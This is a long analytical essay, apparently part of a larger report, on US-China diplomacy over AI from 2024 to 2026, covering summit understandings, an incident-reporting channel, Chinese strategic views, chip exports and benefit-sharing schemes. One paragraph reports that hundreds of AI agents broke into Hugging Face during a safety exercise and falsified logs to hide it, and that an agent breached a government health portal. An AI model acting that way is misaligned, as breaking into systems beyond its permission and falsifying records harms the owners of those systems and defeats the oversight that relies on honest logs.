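The Trump administration put the goal more bluntly in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, *Winning the Race*. The plan opens with Trump calling for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". It recommends tighter chip controls and more effort to counter Chinese influence in the international bodies that set rules for AI. Most of it concerns regulation, power supply and exports. It doesn't propose subjugating anyone, but it also offers Chinese officials no stated limit on what the United States would do with an overwhelming lead.

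In Shenzhen in November 2026, Trump opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. VOA also reported that he had already made clear he did not want to share the American lead with China. His administration calls all AI "super intelligence", or SI, so American statements about SI are mostly about AI in general, not the far more capable systems that researchers call superintelligence.

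American companies send messages too. In May 2026 Anthropic argued publicly for keeping the American lead. In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had described how such a lead might be used. He wanted a coalition of democracies to gain clear military superiority through AI and offer AI's benefits to countries that supported the coalition. Under this plan, the coalition's rivals would eventually be better off giving up the contest and accepting the same bargain.

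Amodei's proposal includes a real offer to share benefits, but China would have to give up competing first and then depend on the coalition's generosity. The same order of steps made the Baruch Plan unattractive to Moscow. Amodei was writing as a company executive and could not commit the United States to anything, but Chinese readers may distinguish less sharply than Americans do between an executive's proposal and US policy.

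### Agreements from Geneva to Washington

American and Chinese officials held their first meeting devoted to AI risks in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, the Chinese complained about American restrictions, and the two sides issued no joint statement. They did not hold a second round under Biden.

In Lima that November, Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their published accounts of the meeting. It was a short political statement with no way to check compliance, but each government had accepted a rule for its own forces.

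Contacts resumed when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. The two presidents agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The first session took place in New York in September, during the eighth round of trade talks. Vice Premier He Lifeng and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the two sides. The Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn reported that China's Commerce Ministry called it the first dialogue on AI under the trade mechanism.

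Later that month, at a summit in Washington, Trump and Xi agreed to establish a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House calls the dialogue the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and says both sides agreed to the term. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's text uses "China-US AI Dialogue" instead, as The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* shows. The two texts are otherwise similar. The governments would exchange views on risks and benefits and meet again by November.

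The choice of negotiators affects what the dialogue can achieve, because Bessent and He manage tariffs and investment and neither commands armed forces. Including AI in the trade talks gives it regular attention from senior officials, but a quarrel over tariffs or rare earths could interrupt the AI discussions.

Trump said at the September summit that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent described narrower aims in a speech on 10 November. He said the dialogue with China was meant to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release.

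### What happened in November 2026

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement. He also said in the interview that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

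VOA found no mention of the understanding in any written statement from the talks. In China's account, Xi called on both countries to guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, but the account mentions no limits on military systems. *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech article from Centrum.cz, points out that the Americans have not explained what counts as human involvement. A commander might have to approve every strike, or might approve a whole operation once and leave the rest to machines. More than a week after the summit, neither government had said how the understanding would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

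There is no clear public evidence that the dialogue's own November round took place or produced any agreement. The Taiwanese news site UDN reported that the two sides had set it for the 27th, again under the trade mechanism. On the 24th, Gilad Abiri wrote in the Chinese magazine Caixin that it was still due that month, and suggested that the next subject should be what developers must do before they release a system.

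In the same week that Trump rejected "globalist" controls, he told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted to regulate AI for safety reasons and would work together on sensible rules, according to UDN's *川習三會習近平指中美經貿加強溝通 川普稱雙方對AI監管有共識*. A Chinese official could cite Trump's statements as a reason to expect either joint rules or none.

### Warnings compared with restraint

| Agreement | What each side accepted | Effect on a state with a decisive lead |
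|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | An exchange of views | None |
| Lima, November 2024 | Human control over the use of nuclear weapons | Forbids an automated nuclear launch |
| Washington, September 2026 | A dialogue and a channel for incidents | None |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 (American account) | Human involvement in major military operations | Forbids a fully automated attack |

The Lima and Shenzhen understandings restrict how a government decides to attack, which can help prevent a war started by a faulty machine. They do nothing about the fear that could lead a rival to launch a preventive attack, because a president could keep full control of America's AI systems and still order them to disable China's missiles.

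The Washington agreement is about exchanging warnings, and the case for it became much stronger in 2026. Nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise and falsified logs to hide what they had done. Australia said an OpenAI agent had also breached a government health data portal. If American agents had broken into a Chinese power company, Beijing could have taken it for the start of an attack. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted by The Straits Times, says it is unclear how either government would convince the other that such a breach wasn't an attack.

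Paul Triolo, a specialist on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that for a channel to work, each government would first have to make its own AI companies report serious incidents. The governments would then agree on how serious an incident must be before one notifies the other, and appoint technical staff to send and receive the notices. He suggests an AI agent's unauthorised entry into the other country's systems as one trigger. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the channel to focus on physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Berkowitz reported in September that it was still unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to disclose.

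Each notice would also reveal something about American capabilities, so officials might hold back. Triolo says the channel's survival depends on how well it protects sensitive information. A government that had attacked on purpose could also report a rogue agent and apologise, and the victim would struggle to disprove the claim. The channel can therefore reassure a government inclined to believe the explanation, but it may not help much with one that already expects an attack.

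China's past use of hotlines is a further reason for caution. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the Chinese defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart. China had cut off several military channels the previous August in protest at House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan. Those channels have since recovered. Military officials from both countries met in Washington in early November 2026 to discuss crisis communications, and in Shanghai later that month to discuss unsafe encounters at sea and in the air, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026).

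That article also reports the American statement that comes closest to an assurance about China's survival. At a public discussion on 1 December 2026, Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's head of policy, said that the United States was not pursuing the "strangulation of China" or regime change there, but would still insist on a favourable balance of power in the Indo-Pacific. He was not speaking about AI. The statement required no sacrifice, and in Patell and Guest's model an aggressive government would have said the same. Still, it addresses the right fear, and a president could repeat it as a formal pledge that covered AI.

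### How far published Chinese views can be trusted

Evidence about Chinese opinion comes from groups with different reasons for writing. Officials speak for the government, often to foreigners. Military authors write for their superiors and may exaggerate a threat to win money or attention. University scholars and company executives can write more freely, but they also work under censorship, and few would publish an argument that the leadership had misjudged the United States.

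Foreign readers see only part of what Chinese strategists publish. In 2023 CNKI, China's main database of academic journals, cut off many foreign subscribers from some of its material. American institutes choose which texts to translate, and an alarming article on future war is more likely to interest them than a dull one on procurement. Silence is especially hard to interpret. If Chinese authors don't discuss a decisive American lead, they may not believe in one, or they may be discussing it in classified papers.

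### Officials: containment, and a list of broken agreements

On the day Colby denied any wish to strangle China, a spokesperson for China's Commerce Ministry accused Washington of trying to suppress Chinese AI. The spokesperson was objecting to new American rules on advanced chips and on remote access to overseas computing power. Global Times' *China firmly opposes US 'business risk advisory'* reports that the spokesperson also objected to Treasury sanctions imposed on Chinese AI start-ups for alleged theft of trade secrets. Bessent, who heads the Treasury, also leads the American side of the AI dialogue.

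The accusation has a long history. In March 2023 Xi told political advisers that Western countries led by the United States were carrying out "all-round containment, encirclement and suppression" of China. The Commerce Department announced its latest rules on 16 November 2026, three days before Xi and Trump met. Chinese ministries protested and threatened countermeasures, but Xi still hugged Trump at the airport, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*.

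American officials say the controls are meant to keep advanced chips away from China's armed forces and intelligence services. That is a legitimate aim, and Beijing has an obvious interest in describing any restriction as aggression. But Chinese strategists can easily see the controls as an attempt to slow China down, because Sullivan and the Action Plan both said that the United States wants to stay well ahead.

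Export controls also affect how much reassurance China would need. In the earlier illustration, Beijing saw a 60% chance that a decisive advantage was possible, a 60% chance that the United States would get it, and an 80% chance that Washington would then use it to dominate China. The overall risk was about 29%. If friendly statements lowered the chance of Washington using the advantage this way to 60%, but tighter controls raised the chance of the United States getting it to 80%, the overall risk would not change, because the controls would have cancelled the reassurance.

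If the controls work, they also prolong any lead. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel covered by VOA that China is still close enough to believe it can catch up. A country that believes this has good reason to wait. A policy that ended that belief could make the United States less safe until it won the race, even if it made the country safer afterward.

In its February 2023 report *US Hegemony and Its Perils*, China's Foreign Ministry also listed the American withdrawals from the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty and the Open Skies Treaty. It said that Washington had left the INF Treaty to develop advanced weapons without restriction. The report is propaganda. It shows an argument Beijing could use to refuse an American pledge on AI, but not whether Chinese leaders privately give the withdrawals much weight.

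### Military authors: AlphaGo and the speed of war

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by Google's London laboratory DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. Elsa Kania's *Battlefield Singularity* (CNAS, 2017) found that the match made a deep impression on the Chinese armed forces. Officers held seminars on what it meant for war, and several concluded that if a machine could outplay a champion at a game of strategy, machines could one day help to command armies.

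DeepMind built AlphaGo as research, but Chinese military readers treated the company's demonstration as evidence of what a rival state's armed forces would soon be able to do. They had some reason to, because American companies often sell to the Pentagon. In July 2025, for example, the Defense Department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. China's policy of military-civil fusion pushes its companies to share useful technology with the armed forces, so Chinese officers may assume that American firms do the same.

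The assumption is too simple. In 2018, after thousands of its employees protested, Google decided not to renew a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage and pledged not to build AI for weapons. But it dropped that pledge in February 2025, so a Chinese officer who had dismissed the pledge would feel vindicated.

If Beijing regards the laboratories as part of the American state, it will take a company's hopes for military superiority as government policy, and an accident caused by a company will look like an attack. American officials using the incident channel would have to overcome this assumption each time they blamed a private firm for an incident. It would help if they could show that Washington had punished the firm.

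Some of the officers Kania studied expected a "singularity" on the battlefield, when combat would become too fast for human minds to follow. This threshold differs from a decisive strategic advantage because both sides might cross it. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that the Chinese armed forces want AI partly to make decisions faster than their opponents. He worries that commanders under pressure will accept the machine's recommendation unless both countries define which decisions people must make. On that view, following the Shenzhen understanding would require the Chinese armed forces to give up some of the speed they want from AI.

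Chinese officers also see serious obstacles. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University reviewed dozens of Chinese journal articles for a 2024 study and found defence experts worried about poor data, unreliable systems and weak networks in their own forces. They fear falling behind, but they mostly describe the slow work of making AI usable and don't expect any single breakthrough to be decisive. The articles came out before the advances of 2025 and 2026, so officers may have changed their minds since.

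### University strategists and technologists

Chinese scholars who comment on the summits pay close attention to Trump himself. Wu Xinbo, who heads Fudan University's Institute of International Studies, said after the Shenzhen meeting that the Republican losses in the midterm elections had not changed Trump's basic approach to China. He told Global Times that officials on both sides now had to put the presidents' understandings into practice (*Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). He Weiwen, of the Center for China and Globalization in Beijing, said Washington needed to take concrete steps to undo the harm from its new chip rules.

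Global Times belongs to the Communist Party, so these comments are close to the official position, but they suggest what Chinese analysts are watching. The Straits Times reported that Trump told Xi they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge of things". He meant it as reassurance, but he leaves office in January 2029, so Patell and Guest's type-shift problem applies.

Fudan University's *Prospects for the AI agenda at the 2026 China-US summit in Beijing* (May 2026) also called for the two countries to move from a "procedural breakthrough" towards practical cooperation, risk management and long-term dialogue. A second Fudan article, *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), was fairly hopeful that the summit had made discussion of AI more pragmatic. Both treat AI as one part of a long relationship that the two governments have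 to manage.

People who build AI in China talk more readily about a transformation. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in a 2024 interview that his company's goal was AGI, which might arrive in two, five or ten years. He said his main problem was the embargo on advanced chips, not money. In September 2025 Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, said AGI was certain and only a step towards superintelligence. Both men have companies to promote. Neither said that the first country to get there would rule the others.

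Chinese scientists discuss the danger of losing control of AI more openly than any other. In March 2024 Andrew Yao, a prominent computer scientist at Tsinghua University, joined Western researchers in Beijing to propose limits on dangerous systems, including a ban on AI that copies or improves itself without human approval. Scientists who fear losing control of AI have a reason to support joint safety work even if they distrust Washington. Their agreement with Western colleagues doesn't show that the Chinese government would trust an American promise.

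There is little public evidence of what any of these groups thinks about MAIM, the proposal for deterrence through sabotage. A government preparing covert sabotage would have no reason to say so, and one that considered the idea foolish might not bother to respond. American analysts therefore have to infer China's likely reaction from its fears and capabilities, and they reach widely different conclusions.

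### Do Chinese leaders expect a decisive threshold?

Mazarr thinks most Chinese experts do not expect a moment of profound disadvantage. If he is right, China currently has no strong motive for a preventive attack, and a dramatic American promise would address a fear that few people in Beijing have.

Chinese policy largely supports his view. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, published the "AI Plus" plan to spread AI through industry, science and public services. The plan's targets are more than 70% penetration for AI agents and smart devices by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. A government that expected one laboratory to decide the world's future within two years would probably prioritize training frontier models far above spreading the use of AI.

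China's behaviour over chips suggests the same thing. Bessent told CNBC that Chinese firms had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 processors, the best they may buy under licence, because China was building its own supply, which he thought was probably many years behind. Bessent wants to present American policy as a success, and there are other explanations for the low orders, including fear of hidden controls in American chips. Even so, turning down useful processors now to become self-sufficient later makes sense only if self-sufficiency will still matter by then.

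Xi's language also suggests that he sees China as the rising power. When Trump came to Beijing in May 2026, Xi asked whether the two countries could escape the "Thucydides Trap", according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026). The phrase refers to the danger of war when a rising power threatens to displace a dominant one. On that view, the United States might be tempted to strike before it is too late, and Xi has good reason to be patient if he believes time favours China.

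This is easier to reconcile with Delaney's 70% estimate than it may seem, because the estimate concerned what China would expect to lose *if* the United States alone developed superintelligence. Chinese leaders could fear that outcome and still consider it very unlikely. In that case, they would be calm now but could quickly become alarmed if an American laboratory seemed to be pulling away.

The evidence from 2026 shows more concern about accidents and misuse. The two governments set up an incident channel, and Xi raised human control of AI in person. But his wording in Shenzhen was not new, since China had already called for AI to remain "always" under human control in an October 2023 initiative. Nothing he or his ministries said in public in 2026 indicates that they had come to expect a decisive American advantage, though they might well have kept such an expectation quiet.

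Chinese analysts may start to take the idea of a decisive threshold more seriously because the White House talks about it constantly. But Americans use the term "super intelligence" so loosely that the analysts may instead conclude it means nothing, and miss a warning that matters. A public promise not to abuse superintelligence carries a similar risk, since it implies that the United States expects to have it soon. This is an argument for making the promise in private, or as part of a wider agreement, while most people in Beijing are still relaxed about the prospect.

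### China's own offers

China has asked for restraint in military AI for years. In a December 2021 position paper, it said that countries, especially major ones, should "refrain from seeking absolute military advantage" through AI. Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 calls on governments to respect other countries' sovereignty when they supply AI products and services. It also opposes "exclusive groups" that hold back other countries' AI, which is plainly aimed at American export controls.

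In July 2025, three days after the White House published its Action Plan, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably to be based in Shanghai. The contrast served China well because it was offering to share its experience and products, especially with developing countries, while Trump was promising dominance. After the September 2026 summit, China's Foreign Ministry described the new AI dialogue with the United States in similar terms, as a way to help make AI beneficial and available to everyone, according to a report on the Chinese portal Sina.

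American officials have reason to be wary of an organisation based in Shanghai, which would give Beijing influence over the rules, and of Chinese appeals to sovereignty, which also protect censorship at home. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected all attempts by international bodies to take central control of AI, an objection that applies whoever proposes the body.

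China's record on military AI is also mixed. In September 2024, about 60 countries, including the United States, met in Seoul and endorsed principles for military AI that included human control over nuclear weapons, but China did not endorse them. Two months later in Lima, it agreed to human control over nuclear weapons in a bilateral statement with the United States. China may prefer to negotiate directly with Washington as an equal rather than endorse texts drafted by American allies.

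The strongest objection to the Chinese offers is that a state that is behind loses little by asking everyone to renounce absolute advantage. The same objection applied to China's no-first-use pledge in 1964. None of these texts includes inspections or penalties, and if China overtook the United States, it could abandon them as easily as Washington could abandon a promise of its own.

China's written statements could still be useful to an American negotiator. China has already said that major powers should not seek absolute military advantage through AI. Washington could ask it to make that a mutual commitment that specifies which acts are covered and gives each side a way to complain about breaches. The United States would lose little by asking, and it would learn something if Beijing refused to be bound by its own words. If Beijing accepted, Washington would have to decide whether it was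 willing to give up the dominance it demands in its Action Plan.

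## Shared benefits and joint projects, and the dependence they create

A country that is behind in AI loses less by staying behind if it expects a share of the leader's gains, so it has less reason to attack. In *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025) define benefit sharing as efforts to speed up other countries' access to the economic and social gains from AI. They write mostly about poorer countries, as do Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2025) in *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework*, and mention rivals only briefly. Dennis and colleagues suggest that if the United States became extremely dominant in AI, it might share some benefits with competitors to reassure them that their basic economic and security interests would survive. They expect this to be harder, politically and for security, than helping poor countries.

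### What the leader could share, and whether it could take it back

The table ranks the main options by how easily the leader could switch them off. Model weights are the numbers that encode what an AI system has learned, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the system without its maker's help.

| What the leader shares | Could it switch the benefit off? | What the laggard would keep |
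|---|---|---|
| Access to models over the internet | Yes, at once | Whatever it had already made with them |
| Computing power in the leader's data centres | Yes, at once | Any results it had copied out |
| Yearly payments | Yes, at the next payment | Money already received |
| Income paid in advance to a third party | Only by pressing the third party | The remaining fund, if the third party holds firm |
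| Chips delivered to the laggard | Partly, by withholding repairs, software and replacements | Working chips for several years |
| Model weights | No | A working model that slowly goes out of date |
| Published discoveries | No | The discovery |

A cautious leader would start at the top of this table. *Sharing the AI Windfall*, an essay on how Washington could trade AI benefits for agreements, describes how much control Washington could keep over such offers. It could provide models one to three generations old, slow them down, filter their answers, monitor their use and cut off access at any time. The essay distinguishes benefit sharing, which leaves the balance of power roughly unchanged, from power sharing, which strengthens the recipient. If Washington wanted China to stop developing very advanced AI, benefits alone might not be enough, because the United States could break the deal and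 leave China with little in return for stopping.

The same essay lists a more unusual benefit, assurances about how the United States would treat particular people, such as another country's party leaders. Such assurances would address Powell's point that an offer can be good for a country and still fail because it is bad for the people who govern it.

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe 2024) proposes benefit sharing as one part of a larger agreement. The United States and its democratic allies would regulate their most advanced AI to prevent catastrophes, share its benefits widely, and use tools such as export controls to stop outsiders from undercutting the agreement. A member that ignored the safety rules could lose access to advanced chips and software. O'Keefe worries that recipients might leave the agreement and keep the chips and model weights, so he wants benefits that are "robust to their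 defection".

The ability to cut off benefits protects the leader against a recipient that cheats. But a rival that fears a decisive strategic advantage needs benefits that would continue even if the leader defected. It is hard to provide both, because whatever lets the leader cut off a cheat also lets it cut off a partner that has kept its word. O'Keefe leaves open whether China could join.

Companies could also make the promise. *The Windfall Clause* (2019) proposes that AI firms commit to donating a significant part of any profits so large that only an economically transformative breakthrough could produce them. Firms would sign before any of them had a serious prospect of such profits, when the promise would cost them little. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) models firms competing to build transformative AI. It finds that firms benefit from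 joining the clause in a wide range of scenarios, and rarely want to withdraw even after learning how capable their competitors are.

The behaviour of real firms is less encouraging. OpenAI once capped its investors' returns and planned to send anything above the cap to its nonprofit parent, but it dropped the cap when it restructured in 2025. A windfall clause also binds only the company, so the US government could still forbid payments to China.

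### Why a revocable benefit may not reassure

The economist Albert Hirschman argued in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945) that a country has power over a trading partner if it can stop trading with little harm to itself and the partner can't. In the 1930s Nazi Germany built up this kind of power in south-eastern Europe. By 1938 more than half of Bulgaria's foreign trade was with Germany, while Bulgaria accounted for less than 2% of Germany's. The more Bulgaria gained from the trade, the more it stood to lose if Germany ended it. By the same logic, a very generous offer of AI services could make a laggard easier to coerce.

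*Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) extended the argument from pairs of countries to networks. Many networks run through a few hubs, and a government with authority over a hub can watch the traffic or cut users off. Its examples include SWIFT, the Belgian messaging service banks use for international payments. After 2001 American officials used its data to track terrorist finance, and in 2012 SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks under European law and American pressure. American data centres would offer both kinds of control. A Chinese ministry that relied on an American model would reveal its questions to an American company and could lose access overnight.

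Dennis and colleagues describe another tactic, in which a leading state could restrict technology that would otherwise have spread through ordinary trade, then offer to lift the restrictions in return for concessions. The recipient would see this more as coercion than as a benefit.

Trade does not always make war more likely. In *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015), the political scientist Dale Copeland studied conflicts among great powers between 1790 and 1991 and found that leaders' expectations of future trade mattered more than how much their countries were trading at the time. A dependent state that expects trade to continue has a strong reason to keep the peace, but one that expects to lose it may fight while it still can. Japan bought most of its oil from the United States until July 1941, when Washington cut off the supply by freezing Japanese assets. Japan attacked that December,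 before its reserves ran down.

Suppose that access to an AI service is worth 2 units to a laggard while it lasts, but losing access would do 4 units of harm because the laggard's hospitals and factories would have come to depend on it. If the laggard thinks there is an 80% chance that access will continue, accepting is worth 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 4 = 0.8. If it thinks the chance is only 60%, accepting the same service is worth 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 4 = −0.4, and it should refuse.

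Copeland had to infer what leaders privately expected, so his finding is open to dispute. Japan was also at war in China before the embargo, which Washington imposed in response to Japanese expansion. Still, his finding fits Fearon's model well. In the earlier worked example, the laggard expected 2 from fighting, and the most the leader could credibly give it was today's prize, worth 1. An irrevocable transfer worth another 1, delivered before the shift in power, would have closed that gap, but a promise of future supply would not.

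### Selling chips to China

American sales of AI chips to China are the best available test of how a laggard responds to a benefit the leader can withdraw. Nvidia, the leading maker of these chips, designed its H20 chip to stay within export limits that Washington set in 2023. In April 2025 the Trump administration began requiring a licence for it, which stopped sales and cost Nvidia $4.5 billion in unsold stock and purchase commitments. In July the administration said it would grant licences.

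Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, then explained on CNBC that the United States would keep its best chips from China but sell enough for Chinese developers to get "addicted" to American technology. He was openly describing the strategy Hirschman had analyzed, in which a country uses trade to make others dependent on it.

Two weeks later, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20 contained hidden controls, which the company denied. Officials then discouraged Chinese firms from buying it. The Financial Times reported that some senior leaders had found Lutnick's remarks insulting.

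In December 2025 Trump offered China a considerably more powerful chip, the H200. Under the terms described in Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right* (2026), sales to China could not exceed half the amount sold to American customers, sellers had to check that the chips would not reach military users, and the US government would take 25% of the price. China approved some imports, with conditions meant to protect its own chip industry, but by late February nobody had delivered any, because American security reviews were still under way and China had not settled its import rules.

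Fear of dependence is only one explanation for China's reluctance. Beijing also wanted customers for Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers, and it may really have suspected hidden controls. Each of these motives gave Beijing a reason to accept worse chips that Washington could not switch off. Chan (2026) told Congress in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* that Chinese chips had nearly 41% of China's AI chip market in 2025. Before 2023, Nvidia alone had held 90% or more. He thinks American controls pushed China's efforts at self-sufficiency "into high gear".

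Other countries have also seen how quickly the terms can change. Shortly before leaving office, the Biden administration published a rule that sorted the world into three groups with different access to advanced chips. Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported in May 2025 that the Trump administration intended to replace the rule, and the administration repealed it that month. This is an ordinary example of the type-shift problem, since one election changed what the United States was offering.

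Chip access may also be least reliable when a laggard most needs reassurance. Jake Sullivan and a co-author, whose argument Brookings summarises, wrote that chip policy should depend on how close superintelligence is. If it is coming soon, they want the tightest controls the United States can enforce. The Brookings essay defends looser controls, but only because it assumes that progress has levelled off, a premise that later models have undermined. Both sides of this American debate would therefore restrict sales if a decisive lead seemed near, and a Chinese planner could conclude that the chips would stop arriving just as the danger became real.

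### China's rare-earth controls

The United States also depends on China, which refines about 90% of the world's rare earths, a group of metals that manufacturers need for the magnets in cars, missiles and electronics. In April 2025, after Trump raised tariffs, China began requiring export licences for seven of them. Within weeks, shortages forced some car factories in the United States, Europe and Japan to pause production. Lutnick said the return of H20 sales in July was part of a deal over magnets. China announced much broader controls in October, then suspended them for a year after Trump and Xi met in South Korea.

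A leader's promise to share benefits is easier to believe if the laggard can respond to a breach by withholding something the leader needs. China seems to have recovered a benefit this way, which suggests that a laggard can hurt a leader that cuts it off.

But countries try to escape dependence once a rival has used it against them. In July 2025 the Pentagon bought a stake in MP Materials, an American rare-earth producer, to build a supply outside China. Advanced AI might also help the leader find substitutes. A shortage of magnets takes weeks or months to cause harm, so it might do little to deter a leader that expected to win quickly.

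### Three offers compared

To see what each kind of benefit would be worth after a broken promise, suppose that the United States offers China one of three packages and breaks its word after three years. Each package is worth $100 billion a year to China while it works. The chips in one package last five years. In the income package, the United States pays ten years' worth of income into a fund that a third country holds. The figures are illustrative.

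| | Rented access to models | Chips on Chinese soil | Income held by a third party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value before the breach | $300 billion | $300 billion | $300 billion |
| Value after the breach | None, and China must replace the service | Up to $200 billion | Up to $700 billion |
| Reversibility | Complete | Partial | Depends on the third party |
| Military risk to the United States | Low | High | Moderate |

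Rented access is safest for the United States because an American company can watch for dangerous requests and refuse them. Some risk remains because Chinese laboratories have used the answers of American models to train their own, a practice called distillation. China would start with very little access. According to Dennis and colleagues, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic did not offer their main chatbots there in January 2025.

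Chips in China would keep working after a breach, though less well without American software and spare parts. They are also the most dangerous benefit to share, because chips that can run a hospital's software can also help design weapons. Dennis and colleagues point out that chips are worth less to a country without skilled engineers, but China has many.

The fund protects China best, and money takes longer than chips to turn into military power. It could still pay for a lot of weapons, since $100 billion is about 40% of China's official military budget for 2025. The fund's safety would also depend on the country that held it. In 2022 Western governments froze about $300 billion of Russia's reserves, most of it held at Euroclear, a financial company in Belgium. Beijing would want a holder willing to defy Washington, but a United States with a decisive strategic advantage might be able to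 coerce any holder. Computing power placed abroad as a hostage would have the same problem.

Cost is another obstacle, because Washington would have to pay $1 trillion in advance, possibly before it had earned anything close to that from AI. Rich countries are seldom that generous even to poor ones. In 2023 only five of 31 donor countries met the United Nations target of giving 0.7% of national income in aid. Shares in AI companies might be easier to give, because they would cost less today and become very valuable only if AI succeeded. But the American government could freeze the dividends or change the law on foreign shareholders.

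### Could sharing speed up a rival's weapons?

Sullivan called the H200 decision "nuts" and said the United States was giving away its advantage. A laggard could use what it receives to build weapons, making an attack more dangerous than if the leader had offered nothing. Sharing could also start a race. Dennis and colleagues cite models in which narrowing the gap tempts a laggard to compete when it would otherwise have given up.

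For example, suppose winning the race is worth 10 and competing costs 3. A laggard with a 20% chance of winning expects 2, less than the cost, so it stays out. If shared chips raise its chance to 40%, it expects 4, so it competes.

Sharing income has the opposite effect. Suppose the winner promises the loser 4. The laggard gets 4 if it stays out. If it competes with a 40% chance of winning, it gets 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 4 − 3 = 3.4, so even a laggard that already has the chips does better to stay out. But the laggard will compete if it thinks the chance that the winner would pay is below about 63%.

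A leader could reduce the military risk by choosing benefits that help mainly with defence or health. Dennis and colleagues note that the United States already shares satellite-tracking data with other governments, including China's, to prevent collisions in space. AI that spots epidemics early would be a similar offer. Sharing cybersecurity tools is riskier, because a tool that finds software flaws for engineers to fix can also help attackers exploit them.

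*Sharing the AI Windfall* suggests offering rivals narrow defensive systems if they stop dangerous AI development and don't challenge the American lead. That would be less risky than sending chips, but a laggard might still think it was giving up its only means of catching up. The military objection can't be fully answered, because anything that helps the laggard defend itself also reduces the leader's advantage, though reassurance is partly meant to do that. Whether the offer is worth the risk depends on how likely the laggard is to attack if it gets nothing and how likely it is to use the help against the leader.

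### Joint projects

A shared laboratory could give the laggard a say in decisions before they take effect, which no payment provides. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), from the research group Forethought, recommends learning from Intelsat, the organisation that Western countries set up in 1964 to run communications satellites. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) bases a detailed proposal on Intelsat. Other writers look to CERN, the European physics laboratory; ITER, an experimental fusion reactor in France; or the International Space Station.

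| Project | Votes | Access to results | Leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelsat, 1964 terms | Weighted by use; 60.1% for the United States at first | Members got inventions and technical data free | By notice |
| CERN | One per member state | It publishes its scientific results | By notice |
| ITER | Consensus on the main questions, weighted votes on others | Members share the intellectual property | Any member except the host, since 2017, but it still owes its share of construction |
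| International Space Station | Mostly consensus, with NASA leading | Partners control their own modules and experiments | One year's notice |
| Forethought's AGI project | Weighted by investment; 52% for the United States | Members earn returns; cooperative outsiders get limited access | Shared off-switches and divided model weights would hinder an American exit |

Intelsat offers some evidence that a leading state can accept a planned loss of control. The United States had the technology to build the system alone. Under the first agreement, its share of the vote could never fall below 50.5%, but the most important decisions also needed 12.5% from other members. Washington agreed in that deal to renegotiate the terms later, and it did. From 1973 it could hold at most 40% of the votes, and the American company that had managed the system was to hand over the job. But these were commercial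 satellites, and the United States had no reason to fear for its security if it lost a vote.

American officials also meant Intelsat to beat the Soviet Union, not to reassure it. They wanted a propaganda victory and influence in developing countries. Moscow launched a competing organisation, Intersputnik, in 1971. Intelsat is therefore a better model for binding the United States to its allies than for reassuring a rival.

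The same is true of Forethought's AGI project. Its founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Major decisions, such as whether to deploy a system, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. America's allies would therefore have some power to restrain it, which Mueller thought might reassure Beijing somewhat. The project would also fund training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen, to get decisively ahead of everyone else. A rival outside the project would then face a larger lead, even if more governments controlled the project.

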